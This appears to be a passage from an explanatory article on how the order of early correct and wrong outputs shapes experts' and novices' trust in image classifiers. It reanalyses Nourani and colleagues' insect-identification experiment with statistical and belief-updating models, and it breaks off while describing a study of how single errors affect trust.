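# How early errors and early correct predictions shape experts' and lay users' trust in image classifiers

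## What does it mean to trust an image classifier the right amount?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, and it then labels new ones. Doctors use classifiers to help judge whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant, and naturalists use them to identify birds, leaves and insects. Few users inspect the program itself. They see its outputs one at a time, notice some errors and miss others, and judge from this how far to depend on it. Researchers in human–computer interaction study how accurate these judgments become, and whether they change with the order of correct and wrong outputs.

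An image classifier outputs at least a label. Many systems add a confidence score, a number showing how strongly the calculation favours that label. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed dermatologists such a score as a position on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). Some systems also show a saliency map, an overlay on the parts of the image that supposedly drove the classification. Neither addition establishes whether the label is right. An insect-identification experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, included a picture of a metalmark butterfly with a saliency map and the wrong label, "Brown argus butterfly". Most people would have no way of knowing that the label was wrong.

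Users can't tell from a classifier's overall accuracy which of its labels are wrong. If it is right on 80 images in 100, they don't know which 20 it gets wrong, so they have to decide case by case whether to accept the label.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

The vocabulary comes from older work on autopilots and industrial controllers. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See compared two kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. To explain both, Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude based on a person's beliefs about a machine, from reliance, which is a behaviour.

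Trust in an image classifier is the user's belief, whether stated or inferred, that its outputs are dependable. Reliance is what the user does with an output, such as accepting it or changing an answer to match it. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, a botanist may trust a leaf classifier and still overrule it on a species she knows, while a walker who knows no botany may doubt the classifier but accept its answer because he can't identify the leaf himself.

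Trust is calibrated when it matches the classifier's accuracy. People can trust a classifier more or less than its accuracy warrants. Lee and See add a further requirement, called resolution, which means that trust should change when the machine's capability changes. Someone who gives the same trust rating to a classifier that is right half the time and to one that is right nine times in ten has poor resolution, even if the rating suits one of them.

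Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Writers often equate it with over-reliance; Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. It seems better to keep the terms separate, since automation bias is a possible cause of over-reliance. The walker who accepts a wrong leaf name over-relies without setting aside any evidence of her own, because she has none.

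### A worked example

In this example, a classifier labels 100 images, 80 of them correctly. One user accepts every output. Another rejects 30 outputs, 10 of them wrong and 20 correct. In the table, over-reliance is the share of the 20 wrong outputs that a user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of the 80 correct outputs that a user rejects.

| | Accepts everything | Rejects 30 outputs |
|---|---|---|
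| Correct outputs accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 | 10 |
| Over-reliance | 20 of 20 (100%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Under-reliance | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |

The user who rejects 30 outputs has some ability to spot errors, since they catch 10 wrong outputs and 30 random rejections would catch about 6. Yet this user ends with at most 70 right answers, while the user who accepts everything ends with 80. The total falls below 70 if there are many categories and the user sometimes replaces a wrong label with another wrong label. Rejecting outputs raises the final score only when more than half of the rejected outputs are wrong.

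A user can trust a classifier the right amount overall and still over-rely on it. Suppose she knows that the classifier is right 80% of the time but knows nothing about the subject of the images. Her trust is perfectly calibrated and her best policy is to accept every output, but her over-reliance is 100% because she accepts all the wrong ones. To avoid over-reliance, she would need to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, and knowing how accurate the classifier is overall doesn't let her do that.

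### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the classifier. Repeated trust ratings ask the same question at intervals, which lets researchers watch trust rise or fall during the session. Nourani and colleagues, for example, asked participants for a rating from 1 (distrust) to 7 (trust) after every five images. They acknowledge that the question may alert participants to the purpose of the study and so change their answers, and that nobody knows whether one person's 5 means the same as another's.

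In a questionnaire at the end of the task, participants rate their agreement with several statements, and researchers average the ratings. Küper and colleagues used a five-item scale with statements such as "I believe in the system". Several items give a steadier score than one, but the score covers the whole session, so it cannot show when an opinion formed. No trust score can show calibration on its own, either. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a May 2026 study of lay users, notes that much research still measures trust as one overall self-report, although calibration is a relation between trust and capability. Whether a 5 out of 7 is too high or too low depends on how good the classifier was, and there is no agreed way to convert points on the scale into percentages of correct labels.

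Measuring perceived accuracy avoids that difficulty. Participants estimate the percentage of outputs that were correct, and the researcher subtracts the true percentage. An estimate of 90% for a classifier that was right on 80% gives an error of plus 10 points. But an estimate can be close to the true percentage even when the participant misjudged many individual outputs. The user in the example who rejected 30 outputs might report an accuracy of 70%, only 10 points too low, after misjudging 30 images out of 100 (20 correct outputs rejected and 10 wrong ones accepted).

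Other measures are behavioural. Researchers can count how often a participant agrees with wrong outputs, without asking about trust. They can also have participants answer alone, then show them the classifier's output and let them revise. Reliance is then the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the classifier's answer. When answers are on a scale, researchers can calculate the "weight of advice", which is the distance the participant moved divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. A dermatologist who first rates a lesion at 70, sees advice of 83 and moves to 76.5 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

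A participant may agree with a wrong label because the machine misled her, or because she would have made the same mistake without it. Measuring switching separates these cases by recording her answer before she sees the machine's label. However, it leaves out every image on which person and machine agreed from the start, and in its simplest form it counts switches to wrong answers and right ones alike. Having to commit to an answer first may also change how people regard the advice, a possibility that Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) raise about their own experiment in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*.

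### Why the measures disagree

That experiment shows that trust ratings and behaviour can differ. Holland and colleagues had 80 online participants judge whether patterns contained more blue or more orange squares, in a mix of 51 to 49, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% (chance) to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and these ratings did not change detectably in either group. Switching, however, tended to rise in the group whose aid improved and fall in the group whose aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, so the evidence comes from the contrast between the groups. A researcher with only the ratings would have concluded that participants were insensitive to a very large change in reliability.

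Self-reported trust is also only loosely related to reliance across people. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that their average correlation was "quite low". Among the dermatologists, Küper and colleagues found that self-reported trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance, a correlation of about 0.24. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.43, between people's stated reliance on a system and their tendency to follow its advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 study of an aid that recommended manoeuvres, reports 0.59 and 0.67 in its two conditions. Even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Trust ratings are therefore some guide to what people do, but a finding about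 ratings doesn't establish how often people accept a classifier's errors.

Part of the reason is that other things besides trust affect behaviour, including time pressure, effort and confidence in one's own answer. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) conclude that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust and behavioural measures to measuring reliance, and that neither is a good substitute for the other. But according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers still measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the machine. As a result, a paper with "trust" in its title may not measure users' beliefs at all.

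Behavioural measures also differ from one another, sometimes widely. In the study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists each judged 24 cases, first alone and then with advice. The advice was wrong on 5 of the cases, which makes 1,115 encounters with wrong advice. The final answer was wrong in 625 of these (56%), which is the rate of over-reliance on the simplest definition. But in 543 of the 625, the dermatologist's first answer had already been wrong, or too close to the middle of the scale to count as right. Wrong advice overturned only 82 (14%) of the 569 first answers that were right.

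A third figure comes from a formula in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026), a review of reliance measures. Its main text describes over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but its appendix gives a narrower formula: correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones on the machine's advice, divided by all cases in which person and machine first disagreed. For the dermatologists, that is 82 out of 1,953, or 4%. The same doctors, looking at the same images, over-relied 56%, 14% or 4% of the time, depending on the measure. The 14% comes closest to what most people want to know, which is how often the machine's advice led someone to give up a correct answer. It doesn't measure whether the doctors could have caught the errors they shared with the machine.

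### What the field measures, and on whom

Raees and Papangelis searched for studies from 2018 onwards and kept 22 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final answers, but the worked example shows that this can be higher for a user who never questions the advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Eight measured agreement and 8 measured switching. Ten used one or both of the measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023: how often people who start wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start right keep their answer despite wrong advice. The dermatologists scored 10% and 86% on these, which suggests that their main failing was ignoring good advice, a problem that measuring over-reliance alone would not have revealed.

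Two of the review's findings are especially relevant to first impressions. Most of the studies treat each decision as a one-off, and few follow how reliance develops as a person gains experience with a system. Also, 20 of the 22 studies tested lay users or crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, and the summary table lists only one study with users from the field in question. The review probably undercounts work with specialists, since the dermatology study uses measures of this kind and is not among the 22. But the imbalance is real, and half of the 22 studies acknowledge the limits of testing laypeople on tasks outside their expertise.

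Studies that do include experts define them very differently. Nourani and colleagues counted participants as experienced if they had at least one year of university coursework in entomology, and as novices if they had little or no familiarity with insects. Küper and colleagues studied dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience and classed those with five years or fewer as "early-career". Nourani and colleagues point out that some researchers use "novice" for students with a grounding in the subject, while others use it for members of the public who know almost nothing about it. One study's novice may know more than another's expert, so a claim about how "experts" respond to errors needs to include the threshold used to define them.

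The psychology of judgement has two terms for the effects of order. In a primacy effect, early items weigh more in the final judgement than later ones, so a classifier's first few errors would influence how people judge everything after them. In a recency effect, later items weigh more. Distinguishing either effect from ordinary learning requires a formal model of how people update their beliefs.

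## What did the insect-identification experiment do and find?

Nourani and colleagues published their insect experiment in the 2020 proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Human Computation and Crowdsourcing. In an earlier study using a video search tool, their research group had found that people's early experiences with a system affected how they relied on it. That study did not account for participants' knowledge of the subject or track their trust over time. For the new experiment, they chose entomology because they expected novices to catch some of a classifier's errors and trained people to catch far more.

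They had three hypotheses:

- Order would affect first impressions only among people who knew the subject. Novices would trust the classifier highly in either order, which would make them more prone to automation bias.
- Among people who knew the subject, those who saw correct outputs first would trust the classifier more overall than those who saw wrong outputs first.
- People who knew the subject and saw correct outputs first would adjust their trust as errors appeared. Those who saw wrong outputs first would go on distrusting the classifier however well it performed.

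### The simulated classifier

An entomologist on the team simulated the classifier by hand. She photographed 40 arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders), wrote a label for each photograph and marked the parts she would use to identify the animal. Her markings served as the saliency maps. Nineteen labels were correct and 21 were wrong, so the simulated classifier's accuracy was 47.5%.

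Simulation let the researchers decide exactly which labels were wrong and when they appeared, but a person chose the errors, and a trained classifier might make different ones. The entomologist's saliency maps were also unrealistic, because they marked sensible features even when the label was wrong. When a real classifier is wrong, its map may highlight the background or an uninformative part of the animal, which can warn the user. Participants were told to consult the map if they didn't recognise an animal, which gave participants with less knowledge a stronger reason to look at it.

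Some of the animals, such as a desert tarantula, were easy to identify, and others, such as a scentless plant bug, were hard. Nourani and colleagues do not report how many were hard, or whether the wrong labels were mainly on easy or hard pictures. This matters for the novices because most people could reject a wrong name for a tarantula, but few could for a plant bug.

### The two orders

Each participant saw all 40 images in only one of two orders, because people who went through the images twice would have remembered them. The 19 correct labels came before the 21 wrong ones in the correct-first order, and they came after in the wrong-first order. The table shows how many labels had been correct at each of the eight points where participants rated their trust.

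| Images seen | Correct so far, correct-first order | Correct so far, wrong-first order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| 15 | 15 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| 20 | 19 (95%) | 0 (0%) |
| 25 | 19 (76%) | 4 (16%) |
| 30 | 19 (63%) | 9 (30%) |
| 35 | 19 (54%) | 14 (40%) |
| 40 | 19 (47.5%) | 19 (47.5%) |

Nourani and colleagues call these orders extreme, and few users would encounter a classifier that is wrong 21 times in a row and then right 19 times in a row. The experiment also had no group that saw correct and wrong labels mixed together. It can therefore show that the two orders led to different levels of trust, but not whether, compared with an ordinary mixture, early errors lowered trust or early successes raised it.

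### Participants and procedure

The researchers recruited 116 people and excluded five because of data collection faults or because their final written answers suggested they had not paid attention. That left 55 experienced participants (28 correct-first and 27 wrong-first) and 56 novices (28 in each order).

The experienced participants were students and practitioners in entomology or related fields. Nourani and colleagues often call them "domain experts", but the threshold was one year of coursework, so a second-year student could qualify. They differed clearly from the novices in their self-rated familiarity with entomology, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers acknowledge that self-ratings can mislead, because novices may overrate their knowledge and experts may underrate theirs. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) later criticised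 the field's habit of sorting people into experts and novices, and called for more objective measures of expertise.

The novices were university students too, and most were studying computing. They were lay users with respect to insects, but many probably knew more than the general public about how classifiers work. The researchers asked all participants how familiar they were with machine learning but do not report whether the two groups differed. Some of the difference between novices and experienced participants could therefore come from knowledge of computing. This doesn't affect comparisons between the two orders within each group.

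Participants worked online for about 20 minutes. For each image, they saw the photograph, the label and the saliency map, then rated how appropriate the explanation was to the system's answer and how confident they were that the answer was correct. They were not told whether the labels were correct, so a wrong label could lower their trust only if they recognised or suspected the error. They rated their trust after every five images. At the end, they completed a trust questionnaire, estimated the classifier's accuracy as a percentage and described in writing how its accuracy and their trust had changed.

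The published results don't show how much better the experienced participants were at spotting errors, although Nourani and colleagues' explanation of the findings depends on that difference. The confidence ratings could have shown how many wrong labels each participant recognised, but the researchers included them to focus attention on the labels and explanations, and report no results from them.

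### Trust during the task

The researchers compared the groups using analysis of variance, which produces F values. These measure the differences between group averages relative to the spread of scores within the groups. The larger the F value, the harder it is to attribute the differences to chance. The most important test here is for an interaction between expertise and order, meaning that order affected experienced participants and novices differently.

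| Measure | F for expertise | F for order | F for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight trust ratings | 39.07 | 17.66 | 26.14 |
| Change from first to last trust rating | 17.58 | 39.02 | 39.02 |
| Error in perceived accuracy | 76.88 | 14.48 | 13.13 |
| Final trust questionnaire | 87.84 | 3.75 | 2.10 |

All the F values have 1 and 107 degrees of freedom (107 is the 111 participants minus the four groups). All are significant at p < 0.001 except the last two in the bottom row, where p was 0.055 and 0.149.

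Experience and order interacted in their effect on average trust (F(1,107) = 26.14). Experienced participants who saw the wrong labels first trusted the classifier less than each of the other three groups. Order made no significant difference to novices' trust. These results fit the first two hypotheses. However, the average covers the whole session, including ratings the correct-first group gave before seeing any wrong labels, so it doesn't show how much the two experienced groups trusted the classifier at the end.

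The researchers present the group averages only in graphs, but the F values can be used to estimate the size of the order effects because the four groups were almost equal in size. For average trust, the square roots of the F values for order and interaction are 4.20 and 5.11. Adding them and dividing by the square root of 2 gives a t statistic of 6.6 for the effect of order on experienced participants. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the same number gives −0.6 for novices. Multiplying each t statistic by the square root of 2/28 converts it to a difference in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of scores within a group.

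| Measure | Experienced: correct-first minus wrong-first | Novices: correct-first minus wrong-first |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Change in trust | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| Error in perceived accuracy | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Final trust questionnaire | +0.6 | +0.1 |

The effect on experienced participants' average trust was very large, since psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large. Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 standard deviations, so the results for novices are compatible with no effect of order or with a moderate effect in either direction.

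To measure change, Nourani and colleagues subtracted each participant's first trust rating from the last. Among experienced participants, trust started high in the correct-first group and fell a lot as the errors appeared, while in the wrong-first group it started low and rose only slightly. The change was significantly larger in the correct-first group, consistent with the third hypothesis. Among novices, order made no significant difference. But participants first rated their trust after five images, when the wrong-first group had already seen five wrong labels, so the measure leaves out any trust gained or lost before then.

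The F values for order and interaction in this analysis are both 39.02. This could be a copying error, but it could also be correct. With groups of equal size, the two values are equal when order has no effect on one kind of participant, which here would mean that trust changed by the same average amount in both novice groups. If one of the values is wrong, the estimates for change in trust in the table above are also wrong.

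### Perceived accuracy and the final questionnaire

Participants estimated the classifier's accuracy after they had all seen the same 40 images with the same labels, in different orders. The true accuracy was 47.5%. Novices overestimated it in either order. Experienced participants gave higher estimates when the correct labels came first, and Nourani and colleagues report that this group could overestimate or underestimate the accuracy depending on the order. These estimates are stronger evidence of an order effect than average trust is, because they cover the whole session and can be compared with the true accuracy.

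The trust questionnaire came from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), a report by Robert Hoffman and colleagues on how to evaluate systems that explain their outputs. Novices scored much higher on it than experienced participants did. The effect of order fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), and the interaction between order and experience was not significant (p = 0.149). Nourani and colleagues cite the novices' higher trust as support for their first hypothesis. It supports that part of the hypothesis, but the questionnaire results don't confirm that order matters only to people who know the subject.

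The non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect either. If order mattered more to experienced participants here, as it did on the other measures, the estimated difference between the two experienced groups is 0.6 standard deviations, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2. That suggests a smaller effect than the one on average trust, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the two groups still differed at the end of the session. Nourani and colleagues do not report a comparison of the groups' eighth trust ratings, which would have helped.

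The questionnaire's content may also have weakened the effect. *Metrics for Explainable AI* recommends a scale with eight items, and some have little to do with whether the labels are right, such as whether the tool works quickly and whether its outputs are predictable. Another item is whether the tool can do the task better than a novice human user, and an entomology student could agree with that while thinking the classifier poor. The scale is also meant for people with considerable experience of the system, whereas these participants had used it for about 20 minutes.

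### What participants wrote

Nourani and colleagues also counted themes in the experienced participants' written answers about their trust. They expected people who had followed the classifier's performance to report falling trust when the correct predictions came first and rising trust when the wrong ones did.

| Theme | Correct-first (28 people) | Wrong-first (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fell | 21 | 5 |
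| Trust rose | 0 | 8 |
| Strong distrust | 0 | 11 |

Three quarters of the correct-first group described the expected fall, but fewer than a third of the wrong-first group described a rise. One participant in the wrong-first group noticed that the accuracy "got much better towards the end" but still distrusted the classifier because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". The ratings alone do not show whether a participant missed the improvement or, like this one, saw it and decided that it did not make up for the earlier errors. The five people whose trust fell while the classifier improved are harder to explain. They may have missed the improvement, or they may have noticed it and grown more suspicious anyway.

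The answers agree with the ratings, but they are weaker evidence than the counts suggest. Participants wrote them after rating their trust eight times, so they may have been describing the ratings they remembered giving. The researchers give no counts for novices, and they do not say how many people sorted the answers into themes or whether those people knew which order each participant had seen.

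### How Nourani and colleagues interpret the results

The researchers conclude that first impressions matter only when users know the subject. They think experienced users who see correct outputs first come to trust the classifier, then trust it less as errors appear but don't give up on it. If these users see errors first, they distrust the classifier, and later correct outputs do little to change that. The researchers connect this with earlier work suggesting that trust is easier to lose than to regain. They think novices' trust was high because they didn't know enough to detect errors, and they advise designers to consider showing new users examples of both correct and wrong outputs.

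Members of the group have since stated the result more strongly. Nourani, Roy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that negative first impressions lead people to lose both their trust and their ability to adapt it over time. That seems too strong, because trust rose slightly in the experienced wrong-first group and eight of its 27 members reported an increase. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025), which Ragan co-wrote, summarises the experiment as suggesting that only people with domain experience formed first impressions. But the novices may well have formed favourable first impressions in both orders, if the wrong labels looked as plausible to them as the correct ones. The results show only that order had an effect among experienced participants and no detectable effect among novices.

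Nourani and colleagues also say that novices suffer from over-reliance, but the experiment did not measure whether novices accepted wrong outputs. Participants never had to identify an animal themselves or choose whether to use the classifier's label. The ratings and estimates show that novices trusted the classifier more than its accuracy warranted, which would probably lead to over-reliance. The researchers also write that experienced users with negative first impressions said they were unwilling to use the system in future. They cite themes of trust and distrust as evidence, but do not report how many people said they would stop using it.

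### The limits that the researchers acknowledge

Besides the problems with trust ratings, Nourani and colleagues note that the written answers were too open-ended to show what made people trust or distrust the classifier. They also limit their conclusions to tasks in which an output is definitely right or wrong, such as naming an insect. It is much harder to say when a film recommendation is an error, and with incomplete data several different predictions may be reasonable. Participants also saw one output at a time, and people who can study a picture of how the whole model works might form their impressions differently.

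The main limit on the finding about novices is that they may have been unable to identify the errors. Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices who could judge errors correctly might respond to order as the experienced participants did. If so, training in entomology mattered only because it enabled participants to see the errors in these particular pictures. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that seeing errors is enough to produce the effect. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) asked 713 people to check where a fictitious classifier had located faces in blurred photographs, a task that needs no special training, and found no effect of order on perceived accuracy or trust. However, the contrast between early and late accuracy was much milder than in the insect experiment. In their single-session experiment, accuracy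 either rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second or fell from 80% to 40%.

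## Does the result show a lasting first impression or ordinary learning?

Experienced participants' average trust was much higher when they saw the correct labels first, but this does not prove that first impressions last, because an unbiased observer would show the same pattern. Suppose an observer recognises every error and always sets her trust equal to the percentage of labels that have been correct so far. Her eight ratings would average about 80 in the correct-first order and about 17 in the wrong-first order, although her final rating would be 47.5 in both. The averages differ by 63 points only because the two orders had given her different evidence at seven of the eight ratings.

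Average trust therefore can't show whether the result is a lasting first impression or ordinary learning. Two other results are better evidence. Trust fell a lot in one order but hardly rose in the other, and the two experienced groups gave different final estimates of the classifier's accuracy.

### What an unbiased observer would conclude

The running percentage is a crude benchmark, because after five correct labels it would make the observer certain that the classifier never errs. Bayesian statistics offers a more sensible one. Suppose the classifier has a fixed probability *p* of being right on any image, and the observer starts out thinking every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a Beta(1,1) prior. The probability of seeing *s* correct and *f* wrong labels in any particular order is *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*. Combining this with the prior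 gives a new belief, Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), whose mean is

(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*)

For 19 correct and 21 wrong labels, the mean is 20/42, or 47.6%. The formula uses only the totals, so the order of the labels doesn't affect the final mean.

The observer's estimate after the first five labels would be 86% in the correct-first order and 14% in the wrong-first order. From the first rating to the last, it would fall by 38 percentage points in the correct-first order and rise by 33 in the wrong-first order. If she mapped percentages evenly onto the seven-point trust scale, her trust would fall by about 2.3 points or rise by 2.0. The fall and rise in the experienced participants' trust differed much more in size, which suggests that the wrong-first group gave the later successes too little weight.

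However, people may not spread percentages evenly over the scale. Someone who thinks any classifier below 50% deserves a 1 or a 2 could go from 7 down to 2 in the correct-first order and from 1 up to 2 in the wrong-first order, without giving any label too much or too little weight. Nourani and colleagues predicted a larger fall than rise, but that isn't proof of bias unless the two groups also ended at different levels of trust.

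The accuracy estimates avoid this problem because participants gave them as percentages, after seeing the same evidence. A participant could overestimate the accuracy without being biased. If she missed 40% of the errors, she would count about 27 correct labels out of 40 and report 69%, but she should report 69% in both orders. The experienced participants gave estimates roughly 1.4 standard deviations higher when the correct labels came first. An unbiased tally of the same labels can't produce that difference, and its direction indicates a primacy effect.

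### When later labels should count more

The benchmark assumes that the classifier's accuracy is fixed, but participants who recognised the errors had good reason to doubt that. If 19 correct and 21 wrong labels come in random order, the chance that all the wrong ones come first is about 1 in 131 billion. A careful observer would conclude that either the classifier or the difficulty of the pictures had changed. She should therefore give recent labels more weight than old ones when predicting the next label.

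*A computational hierarchy in human cortex* (2017) models this kind of learning with human advisers. In the model, a person who finds out whether a piece of advice was accurate updates their beliefs about how reliable the adviser is and how quickly that reliability changes. The more changeable the adviser seems, the more each new outcome should shift the estimate of reliability.

A simpler method gives older evidence less weight. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) fits formulas to people's beliefs about an AI system. One of these formulas multiplies the running totals by a number below 1 before adding each new outcome. If that number is 0.9, a label counts about half as much after seven more labels. The table shows the results of this formula for the insect experiment, alongside those of the benchmark that weighs all labels equally.

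| Images seen | Equal weights, correct-first | Equal weights, wrong-first | Fading evidence, correct-first | Fading evidence, wrong-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 14% | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% | 88% | 12% |
| 15 | 94% | 6% | 90% | 10% |
| 20 | 91% | 5% | 81% | 9% |
| 25 | 74% | 19% | 50% | 39% |
| 30 | 63% | 31% | 32% | 62% |
| 35 | 54% | 41% | 22% | 74% |
| 40 | 48% | 48% | 16% | 81% |
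| Average | 75% | 21% | 58% | 38% |

An observer who gives less weight to older evidence ends the session expecting 81% accuracy from the classifier in the wrong-first order and 16% in the correct-first order. This is a strong recency effect, the opposite of the pattern in the experienced participants' accuracy estimates. But the observer's average expectation over the session is higher in the correct-first order, at 58% against 38%. Higher average trust in that order is therefore compatible with primacy, recency or no order effect.

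However, suspecting that the system had changed can't explain the accuracy estimates. Giving older evidence less weight helps to predict whether the next label will be right, but participants estimated the accuracy of the system they had just reviewed, which was 47.5% regardless of any changes along the way. The trust question was less clear. Participants rated their trust based on what they had observed so far, which one person could have taken to mean judging the whole record and another to mean forecasting how the system would perform.

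### The belief-adjustment model

Psychologists have a standard model of when early or late evidence prevails. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set it out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). A person starts from her current belief and adjusts it as each piece of evidence arrives:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, after the *k*th item; s(xₖ) is how strongly the item counts for or against the belief; and wₖ is the weight the item receives. The reference point, R, is zero when people judge whether an item supports or contradicts a claim. When they estimate a quantity, R is their current estimate, and the result is a kind of running average.

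The weight also depends on the current belief. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) explain in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that the stronger the belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it. Hogarth and Einhorn call this a contrast effect. If a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, a wrong label removes a fraction of the current belief equal to the person's sensitivity to evidence, and a correct label closes the same fraction of the gap between the belief and 1.

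The table follows two short sequences, each starting from a belief of 0.5, under three assumptions about sensitivity.

| Sensitivity at each of the four labels | Correct, correct, wrong, wrong | Wrong, wrong, correct, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.2 each time | 0.60, 0.68, 0.54, **0.44** | 0.40, 0.32, 0.46, **0.56** |
| Falling: 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 | 0.67, 0.75, 0.60, **0.50** | 0.33, 0.25, 0.40, **0.50** |
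| Falling faster: 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.70, 0.79, 0.63, **0.57** | 0.30, 0.21, 0.37, **0.43** |

Constant sensitivity produces a recency effect, because each new adjustment dilutes all the earlier ones. The middle row, which is the Beta(1,1) benchmark written in this form, shows no order effect. In the bottom row, sensitivity falls so quickly that the early labels have the most influence. Some decline in sensitivity is therefore part of ordinary learning, since the fortieth label should change an opinion less than the second. The decline produces a primacy effect only when it is faster than the growing number of labels justifies.

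Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts different order effects for different tasks. If the evidence is all positive or all negative, order should make no difference. With a short series of mixed evidence, people who give a judgement after each item should show recency, while people who give a single judgement at the end should show primacy if the items are simple. A long series should lead to primacy with either method, because people become less responsive as evidence accumulates. The insect experiment combined mixed evidence and repeated ratings, which favour recency, with a series of 40 images, which favours primacy. The model allows for either result, so the primacy effect in the accuracy estimates supports it only weakly. Its explanation is still plausible, because someone halfway through a 20-minute online task who has already decided that the classifier is bad may well stop looking closely.

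Experiments with short series of evidence often find recency, meaning that later evidence has more influence than earlier evidence, even among people who have learned the task well. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) had 40 students use two clues to identify planes on a simulated naval radar as friendly or hostile. The students received feedback over 50 trials, then judged a plane that was off the commercial air routes but had identified itself by radio as commercial. They rated it as friendlier when the radio message came last. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that recency persisted after training designed to help people understand the task, and that it was stronger when the conflicting items differed more in value.

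Longer learning tasks give less consistent results. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes two earlier experiments with opposite results. People judging the link between a symptom and a disease gave more weight to late evidence, while people judging the link between a plant's colour and its region gave more weight to early evidence. Early evidence does not always carry more weight, so the insect result needs an explanation specific to its circumstances.

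Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found a similar split by experience among tax professionals in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*. The order of information affected experienced professionals' opinions about ambiguous cases but not those of inexperienced ones, who were instead swayed by what the client wanted. Experience may therefore change how people combine evidence as well as how much of it they recognise. In the insect experiment, though, the simpler explanation is still that many novices didn't notice the errors.

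### How early labels could change the reading of later ones

A primacy effect can also arise without declining attention. Participants in the insect experiment never learned the true answers, and even the experienced ones must have been unsure about some of the harder animals. It was reasonable for them to consider the classifier's record when they were unsure, because a doubtful label is probably right after 19 correct labels and probably wrong after 21 wrong ones.

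The participant makes a mistake if she then adds that verdict to the record as fresh evidence. She has already used the classifier's reputation to judge the label, so using the label to confirm that reputation counts the early labels twice. *The Belief Update Gate* includes a model of this kind, in which people soften evidence that conflicts with their current belief. Suppose a participant starts from the Beta(1,1) prior and treats each unexpected error as four-fifths of an error and one-fifth of a success, and each unexpected success as four-fifths of a success and one-fifth of an error. After the 40 insect labels, she would estimate the accuracy at 58% in the correct-first order and 39% in the wrong-first order. This fairly mild distortion produces a sizeable gap in the direction that Nourani and colleagues found.

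Biswas and colleagues compared 13 models that could generate a whole sequence of beliefs, and this model fit best for only 32 of 656 sequences. But their participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they had few chances to misread an outcome. Participants in the insect study had many more. If this explanation is right, experienced participants in that study should have recognised fewer of the same wrong labels when those labels came last. Nourani and colleagues' unpublished confidence ratings could test this prediction.

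### How much one error costs

Another possible explanation is that errors lower trust more than successes raise it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how single outputs affect trust. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then tested their memory over 40 trials by asking which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

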